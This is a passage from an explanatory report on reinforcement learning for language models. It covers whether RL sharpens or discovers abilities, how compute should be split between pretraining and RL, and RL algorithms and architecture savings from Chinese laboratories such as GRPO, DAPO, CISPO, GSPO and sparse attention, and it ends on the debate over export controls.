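| Model | Chance of success on each attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% on eight problems, 0% on two | 4% | 80% |
| After sharpening | 60% on seven problems, 0% on three | 42% | 70% |
| After discovery | 50% on eight problems, 10% on two | 42% | 100% |

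Both trained models are ten times as good as the base model on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the sharpened model does worse than the base model because it no longer solves a problem that the base model sometimes solved. The other trained model solves two problems that the base model never solved.

Real data are less clear. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so a model that "never" solves a problem has only failed in the attempts made. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, a test with 256 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of including a correct solution. Lucky guesses can also make a model seem able to solve a problem when it can't. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one.

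### The evidence for sharpening

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained on maths using RL. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on coding tests and maths problems with pictures.

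The RL-trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models hadn't. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. To check for lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning traces for the hardest AIME problems each model had solved. Five of the base model's six clear cases had at least one sound trace, as did four of the RL-trained model's six.

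Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and measured it along the way:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the fall in pass@256 came after step 150, when pass@1 was still rising quickly on the training problems but had almost stopped rising on new ones. Each step used 128 of only 2,000 training problems, so by step 450 the model had seen each problem about 29 times. It was probably memorising them, and some of the fall in pass@256 may be due to that rather than to RL in general. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, pass@256 on new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, very close to the base model's 69.1%. These results are good evidence that short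 RL runs on maths add few new abilities, but weaker evidence that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

Sharpening alone could still raise scores a lot. After 450 steps, the model's pass@1 on new problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If RL could make the model reliably solve every problem the base model solves at least once in 256 attempts, pass@1 would more than double without the model learning anything new.

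Some developers have acted on the sharpening view. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of RL training, describes a test in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL-trained model solved 19. The developer then cancelled a planned longer run. A difference of one problem in 30 is too small to show any loss, and the test didn't cover the kind of long run in which other researchers report discovery.

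### Longer training

ProRL (prolonged RL), a recipe from Nvidia researchers, is the main example of such a run. It trains for many more steps on a wider range of tasks. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and periodically replaces that copy so the model can keep changing. The researchers applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and reported that the result could solve problems that the starting model failed even with many attempts.

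Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a later team that included several of ProRL's developers, found a less favourable balance of gains and losses. *The Invisible Leash?* tested two released ProRL models and their starting model on 3,404 questions about maths, science, coding, facts and puzzles, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model had failed, 39 of them outside maths, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. The starting model had learned from R1 and already solved three-quarters of the questions, which left 841 that the ProRL model could newly solve. The 48 it did solve were about 6% of those.

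ProRL training improved single-attempt scores far more than scores with many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, it raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, although the model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts both before and after training. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised the single-attempt score from 4% to 28% but lowered the score with 1,024 attempts from 40% to 30%.

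Some of the maths results are hard to interpret. The starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the first ProRL model. Random guessing would find nearly every AIME answer in that many attempts, so the starting model's lead may partly reflect more varied guesses. The coding results are more reliable, because a program that passes its tests is rarely a lucky guess. Coverage mostly stayed the same in coding too.

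*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that a single training run can both narrow and widen the range of problems a model can solve. Early training favours answers the model already tends to give, and prolonged training then gives more weight to rare ones.

### Discovery under controlled conditions

Pretraining text is so vast that outsiders rarely know what a base model has already seen. To avoid this problem, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that alter strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned each function separately through fine-tuning. The team then trained it with RL on pairs of functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. They tested it on combinations of functions that it had not used in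 the RL stage.

RL on chains of two functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never been trained on chains longer than two. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-function problems never raised accuracy on chains of three above 2.6%. RL on single functions barely helped with longer chains, so the training also had to include some problems that combine functions.

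An increase from 5% to 30% on a single attempt could still be sharpening. The better evidence is that pass@k also rose substantially on difficult chains where the starting model's pass@k had been near zero. Yuan and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because they tested models on problems the base models could mostly solve within a few hundred attempts.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's skill from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only when earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL produced no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of linked problems, and accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 40% to 69% for the smallest model and from 58% to 78% for the largest. Those scores are averages over single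 attempts, so they can't show whether the skill was new.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining data. They pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar, with rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The task was to shrink a long string to a single letter using at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take too many tokens, so the model has to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a".

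The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. This is much clearer evidence of discovery than a change in test scores, because the pretraining data contained no shortcuts and the researchers could check each shortcut against the grammar.

The shortcuts did not begin to spread until after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single rules at about 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have found only sharpening. They depended on whether pretraining had taught the model to organise single rules into longer simplifying procedures. The main result also held for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that simplified logic circuits.

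In ordinary language models, the same training can produce both effects. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on maths usually lowered pass@1024 on maths tests. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that their Qwen model rarely solved, the same training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also classified the strategies the model used on 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in sixteen attempts by the base model. Some of these strategies were probably not new, because sixteen attempts can easily miss an uncommon one.

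These results conflict less than the debate suggests, because the outcome depends heavily on pretraining in every case. If the base model already solves most problems in a few hundred attempts, RL can make few additional problems solvable. If the model has the component skills but almost never combines them, a long RL run can train it to do so routinely. If it lacks those skills, it produces no correct solutions for RL to reward.

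The distinction between sharpening and discovery also matters less in practice than in theory. Raising a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two is technically sharpening, but it is a new ability for anyone who can't run 10,000 attempts or can't identify the correct one.

### Varying pretraining and RL together

Measuring how returns to RL depend on pretraining requires pretraining many base models and running RL on each, which is very expensive for large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports an experiment that used chess instead. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in games people had played online. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning traces, lists of possible continuations written entirely in chess moves. In the RL stage, the models attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward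 only if they found every correct move.

The team studied 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters with different amounts of pretraining. They fitted the pass@1 scores on puzzles of medium difficulty with

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − 20),

where *L* is the model's prediction error at the end of pretraining (its loss), *N* its number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the RL compute in FLOP. So *f* is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and *g* is the slope. The straight line approximates the steep part of the sigmoid curve.

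Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. At 10²⁰ FLOP, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score (a rank correlation of 0.99 in size). The fitted formula is

*f*(*L*) = 0.031 + 130*e*^(−12.85*L*),

so reducing the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises the predicted score from 24% to 30%.

The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84), and model size had a smaller effect. In refits of the formula that each left out one model size, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to that gain. A developer with more pretraining therefore starts ahead and also gains more from the same increase in RL compute.

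Pretraining also affected the ceiling, though only the 20-million-parameter models were trained for long enough for a ceiling to be estimated. Across ten runs, their fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and a linear fit on pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation.

### How to divide a budget

The researchers also looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Starting RL early on a small budget didn't make up for a weak base model, but with a larger budget, further pretraining reduced the loss by less and less, and RL became the better use of compute. According to the fitted formula, the best share for RL is about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million-parameter one, at the budgets where each model size becomes the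 best choice.

At 28% of the total, RL uses about 0.4 times as much compute as pretraining. For R1-Zero, the estimated ratio was only about 0.005. If the best split for language models is similar to the one for chess, DeepSeek's RL share was far below it in January 2025, which would help explain why early increases in RL were so productive. The exact share matters less than this comparison might suggest, because predicted scores changed little across a fairly wide range of splits.

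The best division of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the metric. In the larger chess models, RL barely changed pass@16, and more pretraining often raised it further than RL did. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most probable. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that already ranked highly. The researchers call raising these improbable correct moves "tail discovery", but a move with a 4% probability would appear at least once in sixteen attempts about half the time, so much of this would count as sharpening in a pass@k test.

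### From chess to language

To test the pattern on text, the researchers pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical text. They saved 14 versions of the model, trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Versions with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. But the team used only one model size and didn't look for the best way to divide compute between pretraining and RL, so the finding that RL's share should grow comes only from the chess experiments.

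Other research on language models supports part of the pattern. Larger models gained more from RL in both the ScaleRL experiments and those of Tan and colleagues. But both studies compared models of different sizes rather than one model with different amounts of pretraining.

The chess percentages are a poor guide to how a large developer should divide its budget. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 50,000 times as much compute as the largest pretraining run in the main chess experiments. The formula was typically off by about 2 points when used to predict one run from the others, but by about 5 when used to predict all the 680-million-parameter runs from smaller models. Chess needs only 81 different tokens and no knowledge of the world, and its loss fell much faster with extra data than it does for language. The team also found that it had omitted a planned adjustment for longer texts during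 fine-tuning, which hurt smaller models most and may have distorted the comparison between sizes.

### DeepSeek's two shortages

DeepSeek has blamed a lack of compute at each stage for a different weakness. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it wrote that too little investment in post-training compute limits open models on hard tasks. It also wrote that V3.2 has narrower world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with fewer total FLOP.

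More RL on maths and coding would be a poor way to fill the gap in knowledge, because a reward for a correct maths answer contains no facts about history or medicine. DeepSeek put much more compute into pretraining its next generation, the V4 models, and trained each on at least 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3.

DeepSeek's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's judgement about its own models. DeepSeek hasn't published versions of V3.2 with more pretraining or more RL, which would show how much of each gap comes from compute and how much from data or methods.

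### Complements with some room for substitution

In economics, two inputs are complements if having more of one increases the return to the other. Pretraining and RL compute were complements in the chess experiments, where models pretrained on more tokens improved more steeply as RL compute increased. Evidence from language models suggests the same but is more limited. The effect also depends on the test. On the easiest chess puzzles, the best-pretrained models gained little from RL because they already solved nearly all of them.

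A developer can still trade some pretraining compute for RL compute, or the reverse. Near the best split, moving a modest amount between them hardly changes the predicted score. Large shifts work badly because a model with too little pretraining rarely produces successes for RL to reward, while even a well-pretrained model may solve a problem only once in hundreds of attempts if it gets no RL.

A developer can start from an open model, as Cursor did, instead of doing all the pretraining itself. But a company that needs a better base model than anyone has released has to pretrain its own. If it takes the compute for this from RL, it gives up some of the gains the better model would have made possible. Moving chips between the two stages can therefore offset only part of a shortage caused by export controls.

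## How Chinese laboratories made reinforcement learning cheaper

Better algorithms and model designs can reduce the total number of chips a developer needs, while moving chips between pretraining and RL does not. Chinese companies have published many of the best-known methods since 2024. Some reduce the memory needed for training or the compute needed to generate each token, while others avoid wasting compute on useless rollouts and failed runs. In the companies' own tests, individual methods halved the number of training steps or cut the computation per token by about three-quarters. These savings can't be multiplied together, because the companies measured them in different units and against different baselines. Outside tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from preventing long runs from collapsing.

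### GRPO: training without a critic

Before GRPO, the standard algorithm for RL on language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, called a critic or value model, to predict at each token how much reward the rollout will receive. The advantage is how much more or less reward the rollout received than the critic predicted.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, describes two problems with the critic. It is usually about as large as the model it helps train, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

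GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt. The advantage of rollout *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so GRPO needs no predictions for individual tokens.

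According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), removing the critic reduces the number of model copies in memory from three to two, leaving the model in training and a frozen reference copy. The algorithm uses the reference copy to penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Memory use falls by more than a third because the critic is also in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter and a frozen copy takes two. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the size DeepSeek used, the total would fall from about 238 to 126 gigabytes, not counting working memory.

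GRPO needs several rollouts for each prompt (DeepSeek used 64), but this need not cancel the saving, because a developer can include fewer prompts in each batch. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total fixed, and the results barely changed.

GRPO saves memory by omitting the critic, but this may reduce performance. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, later developed VAPO, a version of PPO that has a critic. Khatri and colleagues note that VAPO outperformed GRPO and similar algorithms on long reasoning traces, and that ByteDance used it to train large mixture-of-experts models.

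### DAPO: keeping rollouts varied and informative

A developer can generate fewer rollouts by using each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. PPO and GRPO therefore use clipping to keep the model from moving too far on old data. For each token, they divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the model that generated it. A token from a successful rollout stops contributing once this ratio rises above 1.2, and a token from a failed rollout stops contributing once it falls below 0.8.

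ByteDance and Tsinghua University found in *DAPO* (2025) that these limits could hold back learning. Their GRPO run brought the Qwen2.5-32B base model to only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with RL on the same base. The model's rollouts quickly became nearly identical, so it stopped exploring other approaches.

The upper limit was part of the cause. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops it, while the limit for a token at 90% would be 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore favours tokens that are already likely. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the token's previous probability and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token that rose to its limit in every round of training would go from 1% to 50% in about 22 rounds under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

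DAPO also uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed and generates new groups until the batch is full. The plain GRPO recipe punished rollouts that hit the length limit as failures, even when the reasoning was sound. DAPO instead applies a penalty that grows gradually between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens. Finally, it gives every token equal weight, whereas in GRPO a token in a long rollout counts for less than one in a short rollout.

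Together these changes raised the AIME score from 30% to 50%. Dynamic sampling added eight points, more than any other single change. Better handling of overlong rollouts, introduced in two steps, added nine. The team added the changes one after another, so the gain measured for each might have been different in another order.

DAPO's main efficiency claim is that it beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps. However, a DAPO step can take more compute, because dynamic sampling generates some rollouts that it then discards. A full DAPO batch has 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts. If half of all groups are uninformative, as in Baidu's maths run, filling the batch takes more than 16,000 rollouts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also warns about this overhead.

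The DAPO team argues that generation usually has to wait for a few very long rollouts anyway, so the extra rollouts from dynamic sampling add little time. In their test, dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner. This saves time but not necessarily tokens, and the saving depends on the software. Khatri and colleagues considered refilling batches this way but found that it could leave some of their GPUs waiting for others, so they used a larger batch and dropped the uninformative groups.

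DAPO also saves memory by dropping the penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model, so the developer no longer needs to store that copy. The team also released its code and about 17,000 training problems. Since experiments can take far more compute than the final RL run, a working recipe could save other developers more compute than the faster algorithm does.

### CISPO: learning from rare words

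MiniMax found a different problem with clipping while developing its M1 model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to teach an early version to reason at length. The company traced this to the clipping of words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach. The base model rarely used these words, so when one appeared in a successful rollout, the first update could raise its probability by a large factor. Clipping then removed it from later updates on the same batch. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, so most of them left out these important words. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, was less effective in this setting.

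MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, keeps every token and limits only its weight. A token's contribution to the update is

min(ratio, cap) × advantage × gradient of the token's log-probability.

Suppose the cap is 4 and the probability of "Wait" has risen from 1% to 3%, a ratio of 3. In a successful rollout, the token would contribute nothing to the update under GRPO, but it would have a weight of 3 under CISPO. If the probability rose to 6%, the ratio would be 6 and CISPO would cap the weight at 4. The cap introduces a slight bias, but it keeps a few tokens from dominating the update.

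In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. DAPO had needed half as many steps as DeepSeek, but the two results don't establish that CISPO needs a quarter as many, because companies can use different numbers of rollouts and updates per step. Both results also come from one base model and one maths exam.

CISPO's advantage was smaller in the full ScaleRL recipe, where DAPO's loss was only somewhat slower. The curves fitted by Khatri and colleagues imply that, if both versions reached half of their possible gain with the same compute, the DAPO version would need about 16% more compute than the CISPO version to reach 90%. CISPO probably helps most when a developer makes many updates per batch, as MiniMax did, or when the rest of the recipe is weak.

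### Preventing collapse in mixture-of-experts models

A training run that collapses can waste everything its developer has spent on it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose team develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reported in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that collapse under GRPO was often irreversible, even when they went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the settings.

They blamed GRPO's token ratios, which are noisy and cause more trouble as rollouts get longer. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because an update can change which sub-networks, or experts, process a token. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, each update changed about 10% of the experts that processed the same rollout. A token's probability could therefore jump simply because different parameters had calculated it.

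Alibaba first dealt with this by recording which experts had processed each token and using the same ones when calculating the ratios. This made training stable but took extra memory and communication between chips. Its newer algorithm, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole rollout:

*s* = (*P*new / *P*old)^(1/*L*),

where *P*new and *P*old are the probabilities of the complete text under the current and earlier models, and *L* is its length in tokens. This equals the geometric mean of the token ratios, so upward and downward jumps largely cancel out over thousands of tokens. GSPO can then use a very narrow clipping range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in Alibaba's experiments, and it clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens.

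GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, yet scored higher with the same compute. Alibaba had tuned GRPO's clipping range and run it with the recorded experts, so the baseline was reasonably strong. GSPO may also save computation before each update. Generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities, so developers usually recompute them with the training software. Skipping this step would save about a fifth of the operations, though probably a smaller share of the time.

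Outside tests of GSPO have had mixed results. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes an experiment in which GSPO trained the same Qwen3 model about equally well without weighting rollouts by the new ratio, as long as it kept the clipping. GSPO's benefit may therefore come from leaving out rollouts that no longer fit the model.

Khatri and colleagues had more trouble with GSPO. Alibaba's clipping range worked poorly for them, and they needed one about ten times as wide. Several of their runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier version rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Llama 4 Scout, which is a mixture-of-experts model, the type GSPO was supposed to stabilise. Alibaba's result therefore doesn't hold for every model and training setup. Researchers still use the algorithm, and *ACLArena* (2026) adopted it for every stage of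 a study on training agents, citing its stability on long tasks.

### DeepSeek's changes to GRPO

DeepSeek kept GRPO and fixed the expert problem by recording which experts each token uses during generation and forcing the model to use the same ones in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls this crucial for stability, and DeepSeek has done it since the March 2025 version of V3. Alibaba gave up a similar method in favour of GSPO.

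For V3.2, DeepSeek also began to leave out some old failures. It skips a rollout if two conditions hold: its advantage is negative, and the average over its tokens of

log(*P*old / *P*new)

is above a fixed threshold. A high average means that the current model has become much less likely to write this text. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while a failure that it would probably no longer produce can mislead it. Successful rollouts stay in the batch however old they are.

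DeepSeek also changed how training handles very unlikely tokens, which developers often exclude during generation to keep the text coherent. If the training software still counts those tokens as possible, its probabilities no longer match the ones used in generation. DeepSeek therefore saves the list of excluded tokens and excludes the same tokens during training. It also corrected the formula for the penalty that keeps the model near the reference copy, because the old version could produce very large, noisy updates. For maths, it found that a weak penalty or none could work better.

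Finally, V3.2's version of GRPO no longer divides advantages by the standard deviation. In the group with three correct rollouts out of eight, the advantages become +0.625 for correct rollouts and −0.375 for incorrect ones. Dividing would roughly double these advantages, but it would triple those in a group with only one correct rollout out of eight, giving extra weight to lopsided groups. Removing the division probably matters little for cost, since Khatri and colleagues found that three ways of rescaling advantages performed about equally well.

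DeepSeek describes these changes mainly as ways to keep training stable, not as measured savings in compute. They probably matter most in long runs such as V3.2's final RL stage, which lasted thousands of steps. A failure late in such a run would have wasted far more compute than the extra bookkeeping used.

### Rollouts that finish late or never

Long rollouts also waste GPU time. If most rollouts in a batch take 5,000 tokens but one takes 50,000, many GPUs sit idle for most of the generation phase. Moonshot AI addressed this in Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from January 2025, by using partial rollouts, which limit how many tokens the model may add to a rollout in each round. The software saves any unfinished text, and the model continues it in the next round instead of starting again. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the 50,000-token rollout would take five rounds, and the other GPUs could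 keep working.

The disadvantage is that several versions of the model write one rollout, so its early parts are out of date by the time it receives a reward. The ScaleRL experiments suggest that the tradeoff is usually worthwhile. Khatri and colleagues used a form of continuous generation called PipelineRL, in which each new version of the model also takes over half-written rollouts. It saved time without lowering the performance ceiling. They allowed the training GPUs to get up to eight updates ahead of the generating GPUs.

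Interruptions waste more work when training agents, because a rollout may include hours of work with software tools. DeepSeek built a system for V4 that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the system can resume an interrupted training step without running the tools again.

MiniMax noticed that M1 assigned very high probabilities to each next token when it got stuck repeating itself. Its software therefore stops a rollout after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 99%. Stopping early saves tokens and protects the model from the large updates that such rollouts can cause. In the standard runs of Khatri and colleagues, training usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of rollouts hit the length limit.

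MiniMax also filtered its problems before training to avoid useless rollouts. It started with hundreds of thousands of competition-level maths problems and had a strong reasoning model attempt each one several times. It kept nearly 50,000, leaving out those the model always failed or solved too easily. This filtering uses compute only once, while a useless problem would waste rollouts every time it came up in training.

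### Cheaper tokens from a different architecture

Generation takes up most of the chip time in RL (64 of the 80 GPUs in the standard ScaleRL setup), so a model design that generates long texts more efficiently saves compute both in RL and when people use the finished model.

Most of the possible savings for long texts are in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The usual design compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling a rollout's length quadruples the total attention computation.

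V3.2 uses sparse attention instead. A small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens using little compute, and the main attention mechanism then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. This removes about 63% of the main mechanism's comparisons for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and about 94% for one of 64,000. The total saving is smaller, because attention is only part of the model and the indexer must still score every earlier token. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with V3.1, the previous version.

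Changing the design of an existing model takes additional compute. DeepSeek trained V3.1 on another 946 billion tokens to adapt it to sparse attention. If each token took as much compute as in V3's pretraining, this required about 170,000 GPU-hours, more than the 147,000 that DeepSeek listed for the whole of R1. The extra training makes sense for a company that will also serve the model to many users, but RL alone might not have justified it.

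*DeepSeek-V4* reports further savings. When the text is a million tokens long, the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, needs only 27% as many operations as V3.2 to generate a token and 10% as much memory for its cache, the stored data about earlier tokens. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. V3.2 was already a strong baseline because it used sparse attention.

V4 achieves this by compressing the cache. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and select the most relevant entries, as V3.2 does with single tokens. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries, only about 7,800 for a million tokens. The smaller cache reduces the data fetched from memory during generation and lets each chip work on more rollouts at once.

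The savings depend on rollout length, however. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and V3.2 uses 37 billion, so V4-Pro could easily need more compute for short rollouts. A developer that trains agents on very long tasks would benefit much more than one that trains on maths problems with traces of 10,000 tokens.

MiniMax-M1 uses a different type of attention, called lightning attention, in seven of every eight blocks. The computation this requires grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs less than half as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as many for 100,000. But the new design at first caused the generation and training software to compute such different probabilities for the same tokens that M1's rewards didn't rise. MiniMax solved this by using 32-bit numbers in the last layer, which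 also helped in the ScaleRL experiments.

MiniMax then returned to standard attention for its next series, which is some evidence that lightning attention's savings weren't worth its disadvantages, at least for the tasks MiniMax had in mind. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes the flagship M2 as having 229.9 billion parameters but using only 9.8 billion for each token, compared with 45.9 billion for M1. That cuts the work outside attention by almost four-fifths at any sequence length. When training M2 with RL, MiniMax also took account of how long tools take to respond.

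### What MiniMax-M1's $534,700 covers

MiniMax published the best-known figure for cheap RL. *MiniMax-M1* puts the cost of the full RL run at $534,700, the price of renting 512 H800 GPUs for three weeks. MiniMax said this was an order of magnitude less than it had expected, but a comparison with its own forecast doesn't show that another method would have cost ten times as much.

MiniMax's training run for M1 was cheap for what it produced, but no cheaper than DeepSeek's. Three weeks on 512 GPUs is about 258,000 GPU-hours, 1.75 times the total for R1, including R1-Zero, on the same type of chip. M1 scored higher than the original R1 on several tests, including AIME 2024 (86.0% against 79.8%) and the coding test SWE-bench Verified (56.0% against 49.2%), but slightly lower on GPQA Diamond. MiniMax also trained M1 to write up to 80,000 tokens, so its rollouts could be much longer than R1's.

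The figure also covers only RL. Before the RL run, MiniMax continued pretraining an older model on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and reasoning data. If MiniMax used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did for V3, this pretraining took about 1.7 million GPU-hours, more than six times as many as the RL run. Some of M1's improvement probably came from the extra pretraining, and a developer without a similar base model couldn't repeat the result for half a million dollars.

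### Higher ceilings or faster training

The companies mostly tested their own methods against one or two rivals. Khatri and colleagues' comparison is more neutral because they used the same models and problems throughout. The table shows their early test of each change next to a later test, in which they removed that change from the finished recipe.

| Change | Effect when added to the early recipe | Effect of removing it from ScaleRL |
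|---|---|---|
| CISPO (MiniMax) or GSPO (Alibaba) in place of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower |
| 32-bit last layer (MiniMax) | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model |
| Dropping uninformative groups (a simpler form of DAPO's dynamic sampling) | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Continuing half-written rollouts (similar to Kimi k1.5) | Similar ceiling, much faster | Similar ceiling, slower |
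| Different rescaling of advantages | Little difference | Similar ceiling |

The methods apparently fix overlapping weaknesses, so a developer still using plain GRPO could gain a lot from one or two of them, but each further method adds less. ScaleRL kept CISPO in these tests except where it tested a replacement, so the third column doesn't show what would happen without any of the fixes.

Stability explains part of the difference between the columns. The early recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Variants with a better clipping limit lasted about 5,000 GPU-hours, those with the 32-bit fix about 6,000, and those with CISPO about 7,000. The combined recipe was still stable after 100,000. Training that collapses early can't reach its performance ceiling, so besides saving compute, these methods let a developer use more chips to train a better model.

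The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. With DAPO, the performance ceiling rose as the upper clipping limit increased and then fell again, so a developer has to find the right value by experiment. With CISPO, caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave nearly the same results. Where development takes most of the RL compute, as it did for Olmo 3, an algorithm that needs little tuning could save more compute than one that reaches a given score in slightly fewer steps.

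These methods also benefit companies that did not invent them. Meta's researchers, for example, built ScaleRL around MiniMax's loss function and 32-bit fix.

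## Whether scarcity of chips caused these savings

The American export controls probably pushed Chinese developers to fit their software to particular chips, but there is little sign that they led to the RL algorithms. Some analysts credit the controls with producing these savings, because a developer that can't buy more chips has to get more out of each one. On this view, Chinese laboratories would have found these methods later or not at all without the controls. Supporters often cite good evidence that the laboratories are efficient and short of chips, but it doesn't establish that the shortage caused the efficiency. Even if the controls did lead to the algorithms, American developers can also use published methods, and on more chips.

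### Who makes the claim

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) calls efficient new training methods "a direct result" of the controls and argues that American engineers, with plenty of chips, felt less pressure to look for them. According to The Diplomat (2025), Chinese companies might have followed the American path of massive capital investment without the controls. The Internet Governance Project (2025) saw DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses pages of text into far fewer tokens, as a product of the same pressure. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were more cautious, writing that limited compute had "likely catalysed some" of DeepSeek's innovations.

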